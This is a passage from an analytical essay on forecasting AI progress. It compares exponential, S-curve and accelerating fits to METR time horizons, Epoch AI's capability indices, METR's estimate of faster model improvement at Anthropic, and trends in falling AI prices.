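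Even if the score is right, the thirteen earlier models may not belong to the same trend. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2024, that after reasoning models arrived, the frontier was mostly OpenAI's trend. About a year later, in late 2025, Anthropic's models began improving roughly twice as fast as before, and they have since taken the lead. On that reading, the points follow one roughly straight line for OpenAI and then a steeper one for Anthropic. A quadratic fitted to both companies' points would show a smooth acceleration that neither company's models had followed, and its forecast for 2027 would extend that acceleration.

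## Is the growth in task length exponential, or is it levelling off?

METR's time horizons go back to GPT-2 in February 2019. They cover more than three times as long a period as the thirteen ECI scores, which should make a bend easier to detect. The first version of METR's paper, in March 2025, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249 days. A revision that added o3 found 207 days. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, which is nearly twelve doublings. Kwa and colleagues report an $R^2$ of at least 0.96 for the exponential fit, and Ge and colleagues quote 0.98.

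The early part of that line rests on less evidence than it appears to on the chart. Kwa and colleagues began with nine models from 2023 and 2024, whose horizons doubled about every six months, or about every three months when only the 2024 models were counted. To get a more stable estimate, they wrote 66 single-step tasks that take a person 30 seconds or less, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files. These let them measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which fail nearly all longer tasks. Without the new tasks, the trend since 2023 had a doubling time of 191 days, close to the 212 days for the whole period. That agreement is reassuring, but the trend before 2023 still depends on three models and on tasks quite unlike the rest of the suite.

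Kwa and colleagues also fitted a straight line in hours and a hyperbola, but both fitted poorly. They considered a double exponential and a logistic curve but didn't fit either. They wrote that without signs of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". They looked for a plateau where they might have expected one, among tasks with "messy" features such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. Models did worse on these tasks, but for tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both the messier and the tidier ones.

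On its website, METR now also calls a logistic curve a poor fit because growth hasn't slowed. But a logistic curve with a distant enough ceiling would fit almost exactly as well as the exponential.

### The case for a plateau

Ge and colleagues made the fullest case for levelling off in February 2026. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for fifteen frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), by least squares in minutes rather than log minutes. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Its mean squared error was 27.4, against 339.9 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to a typical error of about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential.

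They offer this as an alternative to METR's account, not as a rebuttal. They say that METR fitted an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future, but the appendix they cite contains no such fit and argues that one would be useless. Both sides accept that the data can't rule out a plateau, and disagree only about whether the data give any reason to expect one soon.

Ge and colleagues offer a reason from outside the curve. On their account, ordinary language models improved exponentially while developers scaled up data and model size, and then became too expensive to scale further. Reasoning training arrived in September 2024 with o1-preview and took over as the source of growth, but it too will run out. They write the horizon $h$ of a model released on date $d$ as

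$$h=\gamma_1\,b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\,r(d)\big),$$

where $b$ is base capability, $r$ is reasoning capability (zero for models without it), and the two $\gamma$s set their weights. Each capability follows its own S-curve. Because the two multiply, a new technology can keep the total growing after the old one has stalled. In the fitted version, base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and levels off afterwards.

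They also prove a theorem about a simpler model, in which capability is the product of $k$ S-curves, one per technology, with evenly spaced inflection points. While all $k$ technologies are early in their S-curves, each grows exponentially, so the product's growth rate is $k$ times that of any one of them. As each technology matures, it stops adding to the growth rate. With three technologies, the rate falls from 3 units to 2, then 1, then roughly zero. After the last inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling and can never exceed that ceiling.

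The theorem is correct, but its plateau follows from the assumption that the number of technologies is fixed at the start, so progress must stop when the last one matures. If researchers keep adding new ones, growth need not end. The theorem also implies that the doubling time lengthens from one stage to the next, whereas the doubling time in METR's data has shortened since 2024. The fitted model can produce a shortening doubling time because the "1 +" in its formula lets reasoning arrive late and speed up growth, but the theorem leaves that term out.

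Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of their analysis. They tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to, their models have more parameters than METR's, and they call the comparison of errors unfair because the methods minimize different things. They say that the assumption that capabilities multiply needs much more work, and that continued exponential growth is plausible. They leave the question of whether the next breakthrough will come to people who know the field. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but they still disclaim any rigorous forecast in its abstract.

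They trust one of their comparisons too much. They also tried the two-part model with exponentials in place of the S-curves, and they take its error of 2,875 as a sign that S-curves are more plausible. But METR's single exponential is a special case of that model, with the reasoning term set to zero, and its error is only 340. The more flexible model can fit at least as well as its special case, so much of its error must come from the fitting method, which targeted success on individual tasks and not the horizons themselves.

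### Minutes against logarithms

Measuring errors in minutes may account for some of the S-curve's advantage, because METR's exponential was fitted to minimize errors in the logarithm of task length. To compare the curves fairly, we can refit them to twelve of the fifteen models, using METR's original estimates and leaving out GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and o1-preview. The last column gives each curve's forecast for 5 February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out.

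| Curve and fitting method | Mean squared error, minutes² | GPT-2 | GPT-4 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's measurements | | 2 seconds | 5.4 minutes | about 12 hours |
| Exponential, errors in logs | 354 | 1.6 seconds | 4.7 minutes | 3.0 hours |
| Exponential, errors in minutes | 83 | 0.5 seconds | 3.5 minutes | 4.2 hours |
| S-curve, errors in minutes | 36 | under a millisecond | about 20 seconds | 3.2 hours |

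Refitting the exponential in minutes removes about three-quarters of its error. The S-curve still fits better by about 5 points of AICc, so its advantage isn't purely an artefact. But it gets a few minutes closer on the latest models by fitting the early ones very badly. It makes GPT-4's horizon about sixteen times too short and GPT-2's thousands of times too short. These misses hardly count when error is measured in minutes, because the curve can underestimate GPT-2's horizon by at most 2 seconds.

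Errors in logs suit METR's data better than errors in minutes, because the uncertainty in minutes is much larger for models that can do longer tasks. On the original suite, METR gave GPT-4 an interval from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes and GPT-5 one from 68 to 281. Both intervals span a factor of about four, as we'd expect if errors are roughly constant in logs. On a log scale the twelve points bend slightly upwards, so lowering the ceiling of an S-curve only makes the fit worse, and the best fit is an S-curve with no ceiling, which is an exponential.

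The conclusion from the fit in minutes is also fragile. The data stop just before Claude Opus 4.5, which METR estimated at 289 minutes in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. If we add it to the twelve models, the inflection point disappears. The fit in minutes then keeps improving as the S-curve's ceiling rises, until the curve becomes an exponential that doubles about every 140 days. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this one point can't prove that growth is exponential, but it does show that the June 2025 inflection depended on where the data ended.

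The same mismatch affected an online analysis that found a hyperbola fitted METR's horizons better than an exponential. A reader who checked the code saw that it fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, and then scored both on the horizons. When both curves were fitted in the same way, the exponential did better, with a total error of 0.107 against the hyperbola's 0.141. The analyst agreed and corrected the post. The same mistake can therefore make growth look as if it is about to explode or about to stop, depending on which curve the exponential is compared with.

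### What the next models scored

The S-curve in the table levels off at just under 4 hours, but METR published an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 on its newer task suite, which had raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, more than for any other model. Raising the curve's ceiling by 55% would bring it to about 6 hours, half the measured horizon.

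Ge and colleagues had also suggested that the horizon might grow linearly, by a fixed number of hours each year, but this also fit later results poorly. From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon grew by about 134 minutes in just under a year. At that pace, reaching 12 hours would have taken nearly four more years, but it took eleven weeks.

Their two-part model made a fairer prediction, because it expected levelling off only after July 2026. METR's long-run exponential stood at about 5 hours then. Each of the model's two components can at most double after its inflection point, and both were at or past theirs, so the model's ceiling can't be much above 20 hours. By November, according to Faisal's account of METR's latest update, the best models could finish tasks of about a working week. Even allowing for the change of task suite, the two-part model's forecast looks wrong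 too.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ranks the S-curve first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of official forecasts of solar power and birth rates. He accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but thinks it is a mistake to assume that it ends at about the moment someone analyses it. He argues that anyone who predicts a plateau should either explain what will cause it or accept some neutral default. His own default is that an unexplained trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

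The criticism is fair when applied to the plain S-curve but less so when applied to the whole paper, because Ge and colleagues did propose a cause. One of Alexander's own examples resembles their theory. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, with a new one taking over as the old one reached its limits. It stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for another generation. Forecasters who extended the trend would have been right for decades, through every change of engine, but badly wrong once the record stopped rising.

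METR's original line did not predict Claude Opus 4.6's result either. In the table, the exponential fitted in logs forecast 3.0 hours, slightly less than the S-curve did. All three curves were too low by a factor of about three or four. The result is evidence against a plateau in 2025 and equally strong evidence against the seven-month doubling time.

It also doesn't rule out higher ceilings. Suppose the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and its ceiling is 120 hours, about three working weeks, with an early doubling time of 131 days. The next table compares this S-curve with an exponential that keeps doubling every 131 days.

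| Date | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 120 hours |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| November 2026 | 55 hours | 41 hours |
| March 2027 | 108 hours | 60 hours |
| March 2028 | 750 hours | 105 hours |

In November 2026 the exponential and the S-curve are both close to a working week, and the gap between them is smaller than METR's usual uncertainty about a single model. They are still less than one doubling apart at the S-curve's inflection point in March 2027, but a year later they differ sevenfold. So the failure of a predicted plateau at 4 hours gives us little reason to doubt one at 120 hours, though anyone who proposes it now has to explain why the ceiling should be there.

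METR's newer results also suggest that task length might be the wrong thing to watch for some kinds of work. Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks to the suite in November 2026, including some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The difference may arise because developers can train a model by trial and error far more easily when a computer can check the answer.

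These levels are low, but that doesn't mean progress is slow. On the original suite, models did worse on messy tasks than on less messy ones but improved just as quickly on both. We'd need several years of scores on judgment tasks to know whether that is still true.

### Four shapes and one dataset

The reanalysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* avoids the dispute over minutes and logarithms by using the models' successes and failures on individual tasks. Like the ECI, it gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs, plus a random part, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Ability then follows one of four curves over time. A straight line means exponential growth in the time horizon, a quadratic means superexponential growth, a power law can bend either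 way, and an S-curve puts a ceiling on the horizon.

On METR's newer suite, the four curves' scores for predicting held-back data (the ELPD from the earlier section on statistical tests) differ by at most about 6 points, but their forecasts differ by years. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a given threshold, with 95% intervals in brackets. AI Futures, a forecasting group, uses the 125-year threshold for an AI that could automate coding.

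| Curve for ability | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

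The near tie in scores is weaker evidence than it seems that the four shapes fit equally well. In a model of this kind, leave-one-out cross-validation usually holds back one AI's result on one task. The AI's other results already show its ability, so the shape of the curve over time adds little to the prediction. The scores would therefore barely distinguish the four shapes even if one of them were badly wrong about 2028.

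In the fitted power law, an exponent of 1 would mean that ability rises in a straight line and task length grows exponentially. A lower exponent would mean slower-than-exponential growth, and a higher one faster. The estimate was above 1, so the data gave no support to slower-than-exponential growth. However, a power law bends the same way throughout, so it can only detect a slowdown that is already under way. An S-curve fits the data equally well because it can speed up through the whole observed period and flatten afterwards. The data therefore count against a slowdown that had begun by early 2026, but not against one that begins later. They are also uninformative about a finite-time singularity, where the curve reaches infinity at a particular date. Fitting such a curve returned almost exactly the range of dates that the analyst had assumed beforehand.

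The straight line's doubling time is 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The analyst warns that all the intervals are too narrow, because the model treats each task's human time as exactly known. Later results also suggest faster growth than the straight line predicts. If the best horizon was about 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach one month (167 working hours, as Kwa and colleagues count it) around July 2027. That date is within the intervals for the quadratic and the power law, but eight months before the straight line's interval begins. I'd treat this as only a hint, because the later results use a different task suite.

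The post's other main claim is that METR overstates horizons at 80% success by about a factor of ten. A model with an 80% chance of completing an hour-long task of average difficulty would have a lower success rate across all hour-long tasks, because the harder ones lower the rate more than the easier ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's original figure was about 15 minutes. The reanalysis gives 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and less than one minute for randomly chosen tasks. Using random instead of average tasks delays the projected date of a one-month horizon at 80% success by 11 to 20 months, depending on the curve.

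Thomas Kwa, lead author on METR's paper, replied in the comments that METR fits its curve to all tasks of a given length, including hard ones, so its figures are already closer to the random-task definition. The analyst conceded that the post had described METR's method wrongly. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, also replied, having built a similar Bayesian model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry's best guess at the reason was that the post lumps together tasks that people had been timed on and tasks whose lengths experts had estimated, so errors in the estimates look like real differences in difficulty. 80% horizons aren't reliable when two careful statistical models differ this much. The dispute matters much less for the shape of the trend, because the choice of method moves every AI model's horizon in the same direction.

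Kwa also objected that the post had used only the newer suite, and guessed that a straight line or a gently accelerating power law would best fit the whole period since 2019. The analyst refitted all four curves to the combined data, and their scores were even closer, within about 3 points of one another. But the models released before Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) put a kink in the series that none of the four smooth curves could fit well.

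## Has progress sped up instead?

The kink in METR's series around mid-2024 looks like a speed-up. In April 2026, Epoch AI checked for a speed-up in four measures of capability, using rolling-origin tests to see which of eight curves forecast each measure best. Progress on three of the four had sped up since 2023.

| Measure | What goes into it | Tests start from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | June 2024 | Faster |
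| METR's time horizon, in logs | 228 tasks, mostly software | January 2024 | Faster |
| Mathematics index | MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME, MathArena | September 2024 | Faster |
| WeirdML index | Unusual machine-learning problems | January 2025 | Steady |

Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways and reached broadly the same conclusions with all four. One version kept only the record-setting models. Another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record, which reduces the bias from selecting models that scored highest partly by luck. The other two gave every day a value, either by holding the best score flat until the next record or by drawing a straight line between records. The straight-line version stops a burst of releases from looking like faster progress.

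Three of the eight curves were made of straight lines: a single line, a pair of independent lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a line that could bend once if BIC justified it. The other five were smooth: a line with a logarithmic boost, $y=a+t(b+c\ln t)$, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. METR's horizons were in logs, so an exponential fitted to them is a double exponential in hours.

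For each test, the analysts fitted a curve to the data up to a cut-off and measured its typical error on later models. They scored forecasts over five ranges, from the next model to a year ahead, having chosen in advance to treat six months as the main range. They then dropped single observations, or a tenth of the days at a time, to see whether the best curve changed. They did not rule out any curve that beat the original best in at least 5% of these trials.

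Two independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit best across the three measures on which progress sped up. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several of the accelerating curves fit almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

### What the test could and couldn't find

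Epoch AI let the smooth curves bend only upwards, so the study compared steady progress with accelerating progress and excluded any smooth curve that slowed.

This restriction matters most for WeirdML, where the single straight line forecast best and a slowing curve might have forecast even better. It matters less for the other three measures, because the line for reasoning models could have been flatter than the line for the other models but was steeper.

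The study also had few independent tests. June 2024 to April 2026 contains only three full, non-overlapping six-month periods, so the ECI result rests on about three separate forecasts, however many cut-offs the analysts used. WeirdML had two such periods.

The winning curve also relied on hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 couldn't have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, since OpenAI didn't release the first ones until September. The pair of lines describes what happened well, but its low error doesn't show that anyone could have used it to predict the speed-up. Epoch AI adds that developers began using more computing power for each answer and training more heavily by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) within the same few months, so the split between reasoning models and the rest could reflect any of these changes.

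### Two other estimates for the same index

Epoch AI has published two other pairs of growth rates for the ECI. When it split the data by date, it found about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after. When it split the data by type of model, it found 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. The faster rates nearly agree because OpenAI's reasoning models set most of the records after September 2024. The slower rates differ because the 8 covers the whole frontier before April 2024, while the 6 covers only non-reasoning models, including those released after reasoning models had taken the lead.

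The figure of 8 also depends on very uncertain early scores. In Epoch AI's table, the best score rose from 109.0 for Google's GLaM in December 2021 to 127.3 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, an average of 7.9 points a year. If we start with GPT-3.5 in March 2022 instead, the average is only 4.2. The interval for GLaM's score runs from 89.1 to 116.2, so the pace from GLaM to GPT-4 Turbo could have been anywhere from about 5 to 16 points a year. At the top of that range, there would be no speed-up. Epoch AI warns readers to be cautious with ECI estimates from before 2023.

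The estimated date of April 2024 is odd because it is five months before the first reasoning models. Progress may have sped up before those models appeared. The best score rose by 5 points between April and May 2024, from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 1.5 Pro, and neither is a reasoning model. But the intervals for the two scores overlap, so much of that gain could be noise.

The other possibility is that the September jump made the bend appear earlier. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3 in May 2024. At 6 points a year, the best score would have reached about 134.1 by 12 September, but o1-mini scored 136.4, a jump of 2.3 points. The faster line after the jump gained 8 points a year more than the slower one, so extended backwards it crosses the slower line about 0.29 of a year before the jump, at the end of May 2024. A broken line whose two parts have to meet can't reproduce a jump, so its best bend would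 probably fall between late May and September. The jump could therefore explain a bend a few months before the first reasoning models, but not one as early as April. The scores are too uncertain for that difference to be strong evidence, since each extra point of jump would move the crossing about six weeks earlier.

Epoch AI estimates that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would cut a seven-month doubling time to five months. The speed-up in the ECI was much larger, at 90%.

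### From seven months to 3.6

METR's published doubling times have fallen by about half since March 2025, but the models, the period covered and the task suite all changed too. The first version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues gave a doubling time of 212 days, about seven months, for 2019 to early 2025. METR published the following comparison in January 2026, with intervals in brackets.

| Trend begins | Old suite, 170 tasks | Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks |
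|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Within each column, only the period changes. On the old suite, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by 44%. Switching to the new suite, shown across each row, cuts it by about a fifth in the rows for 2023 and 2024. For the new suite, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, and it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. The two intervals for the trend since 2023 overlap, but this is weaker evidence that the suites agree than it seems, because the intervals show how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks were the same.

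The bottom row probably exaggerates the speed-up, because its trend starts in 2024 and so includes the recovery from a lull but not the lull itself. On the newer suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o had only about 5 minutes fourteen months later, a gain of half a doubling. The horizon then doubled about every 93 days from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5.

To include both, we can compare two longer stretches on the old suite. The horizon doubled every 203 days on average from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and every 172 days from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. By this rough measure, which uses only the models at each end, growth was about 18% faster in the second stretch. The ECI has the same lull, with a rise of only 2.5 points from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, so a break in 2024 looks sharper there as well.

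On 3 March 2026, METR made the correction that lowered recent models' horizons. Until then, according to its note on modelling assumptions, it had mistakenly fitted each model's success curve with a penalty on the parameters.

Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which used yet another set of tasks. That is about 110 days, or roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original pace. But 110 days falls between the 131 and 89 days METR reported in January, and inside the January interval for the trend since 2023. The new figure supports the faster pace METR had already found, but it is little evidence of a further speed-up.

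Newsroom America describes the original chart as showing a doubling every four months, but that figure is for the trend since 2023. The seven-month figure comes from much the same chart with a different starting date.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The clearest claim of a recent speed-up concerns a single company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. Its staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, had spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing researchers and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the numbers.

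The published evidence comes from AECI, a version of the ECI that Anthropic calculates for its own models, including some it hasn't released. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method could remove nearly all of the speed-up, even though the interval seems to exclude that.

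When METR included models from every developer, the ratio dropped to 1.4. METR suggested that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

Most of the evidence METR found most informative isn't public. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed this evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. An outside forecaster can give METR's judgment some weight, since its staff saw more than anyone else outside Anthropic, but can check only the AECI trend.

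Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy applies if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. The estimated ratio is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below 2.

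METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is similarly tentative. It agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed low catastrophic risks, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### A jump can look like a new slope

If one unusually good model lifts the frontier and progress then continues at its old pace, a line through the whole period will still be steeper than before. For a jump of $J$ points halfway through a period of $T$ years, with models at even intervals, the fitted slope rises by about

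$$\frac{3J}{2T}.$$

Over a single year, a jump of 9 points would add about 14 points to the annual pace. That is enough to raise the earlier AECI pace from roughly 15 points a year to the 29 on METR's chart, without any lasting speed-up.

Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new Anthropic line above its Opus models, is a good candidate for such a jump. It arrived about halfway through METR's recent period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single step at Mythos, with no other change in pace, could explain the results of the public models alone. But METR's chart also includes newer internal models, and Mowshowitz argues that these rule out that explanation because their results kept rising faster than the old pace after the step.

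A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with an AI coding tool and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. The ratio rose to 1.69 when dprkay allowed ten weeks for the new model to affect Anthropic's research. Both figures are lower than METR's 1.9 but within its interval. The Opus models alone gave a slope of 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. Those lines would soon cross, so the two slopes can't both last. dprkay's best guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently, though the error bars are large enough that the pattern could be noise.

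The objection is weaker for the speed-up of 2024. Epoch AI fitted a pair of lines that allowed for a jump and still found a steeper slope after it. Later scores support that result. If reasoning models had lifted the ECI to about 137 in September 2024 and progress had then returned to 8 points a year, the best score in June 2026 would have been about 151, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt noted that progress on METR's tasks that year had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

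Even if one company's progress really did speed up, the field as a whole may not have sped up again. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two, roughly a year apart. The frontier is not moving four times as fast as before 2024, as it would be if its pace had doubled twice. Anthropic may have got the gains from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. This would also help explain why METR's ratio fell to 1.4 with all developers included, because the earlier period would already contain OpenAI's faster progress.

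METR disagrees about the cause. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for most of Anthropic's current speed-up, but its reasons are redacted. The dates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because the line would be steeper from late 2025 under either one.

A similar dispute followed METR's report of 24 November on OpenAI's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. METR rearranged OpenAI's published data on how well its models predict text and found a kink around March 2026. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the kink may reflect a backlog. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply that research and a large stock of unused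 computing power within months. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but thinks any account of a lasting speed-up has to be more convincing. A backlog can be used up only once, so models from 2027 should help show which account is right.

### How general is the speed-up?

The three measures that sped up together overlap heavily, so they count for less than three independent measures would. They cover many of the same models, and some of the mathematics tests are also used to calculate the ECI. All three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have worked hardest to improve their models. If reasoning training raised scores in both fields, the agreement confirms that the training worked there, but it is much weaker evidence about fields where the same training is harder to apply.

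Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where a computer can't easily check the answer. WeirdML gives this some support, although its answers are also easy to check. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. If the speed-up doesn't carry over even to a slightly unusual kind of machine-learning problem, it may not carry over to work that is harder to check. But the WeirdML series is so short that a real speed-up could easily have gone unnoticed.

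METR's newer tasks test judgment more directly. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the tasks, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. But as with the messy tasks in METR's original suite, low scores don't show that progress is slow.

Data from inside the companies would be a better guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal use with METR-style horizons projected from ECI scores. At 80% success, the projections are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of that size would push back forecast dates without changing the growth rate. More seriously, Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the projections did between June and October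 2026.

Four months of data is very little, and the projections are not measured horizons. METR's 80% horizons are also disputed by a factor of two or more, even on its own tasks. So Naam's comparison can't show that the speed-up is entirely absent from real work. But it does give forecasters reason to use the faster trend for software and mathematics with checkable answers, and a slower one for messier research until several years of internal data are available.

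## Do falling AI prices follow a steady or a slowing curve?

In Epoch AI's latest data, the price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, then more slowly. But averaged across levels, prices have fallen about 13-fold a year. Both results depend on how the analyst builds the series.

A price series usually starts with the first model to reach a chosen benchmark score and adds an entry whenever the price of reaching that score falls. Epoch AI published the data behind its March 2025 estimates, including this series for matching GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond.

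| Model | Released | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 |

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these prices gives a fall of about 43-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's figure of 40-fold. Leaving out either GPT-4 or Phi 4 raises the estimate to 76-fold. On a log scale, two-thirds of the total fall came in the eleven weeks between Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

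Dozens of other models reached the same score but never entered the series, because a cheaper model with that score was already on sale. Raising the required score shortens the series further, since it can't begin until a model reaches the new score.

| Score to match | Entries | Period covered | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam | 9 | 34 months | about 12-fold |
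| GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU | 6 | 19 months | about 9-fold |
| GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond | 6 | 21 months | about 40-fold |
| GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond | 4 | 7 months | about 900-fold |

The second and last rows are the ends of the range Epoch AI reported, 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The upper end depends on a single model, Microsoft's small Phi 4. Without it, the other three points give a fall of about 31-fold a year. Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest drops were also the most recent, so it was less clear that they would last.

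### Thirteenfold on average, but slower with age

Epoch AI's newer estimate pools many levels of performance. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. The fall was 7- to 10-fold on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

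The estimate uses the cost of answering a question instead of the price per token, which matters because reasoning models differ greatly in how many tokens they use. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight such models on twelve kinds of task. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but it cost 38% more over all the tasks.

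*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the Epoch AI report (Roodman and Bye, 2026), adds that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium until competitors match its performance.

The next table compares two forecasts for a newly reached level. The slowing forecast assumes that the rate of price decline falls from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years, steadily on a log scale, and then stays constant.

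| Years since a model first reached the level | Total fall, steady 13-fold a year | Total fall, slowing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13-fold | 37-fold |
| 2 | 170-fold | 350-fold |
| 3 | 2,200-fold | 1,600-fold |
| 5 | 370,000-fold | 36,000-fold |

The steady forecast underestimates the fall in prices at first, is roughly right around the third year, and overestimates the fall by a factor of ten by the fifth. The overestimate is larger if the slowing continues past the second year. The slowing curve is therefore the better choice for someone budgeting for one fixed task, such as sorting customer emails.

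The average price across levels can still fall steadily, because developers keep reaching new levels and the data always include some whose prices are in their early, steep phase. If the frontier advanced more slowly, fewer levels would be new, and the average would fall more slowly even if each level's price behaved as before. A steady price trend is therefore partly a result of steady progress in capability, so it isn't independent evidence of that progress.

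In Roodman and Bye's main example, the price fell much faster than on either curve. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell 725-fold in less than 18 months, from $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004. At a rate of 13-fold a year, it would have fallen about 47-fold.

### Why other estimates differ

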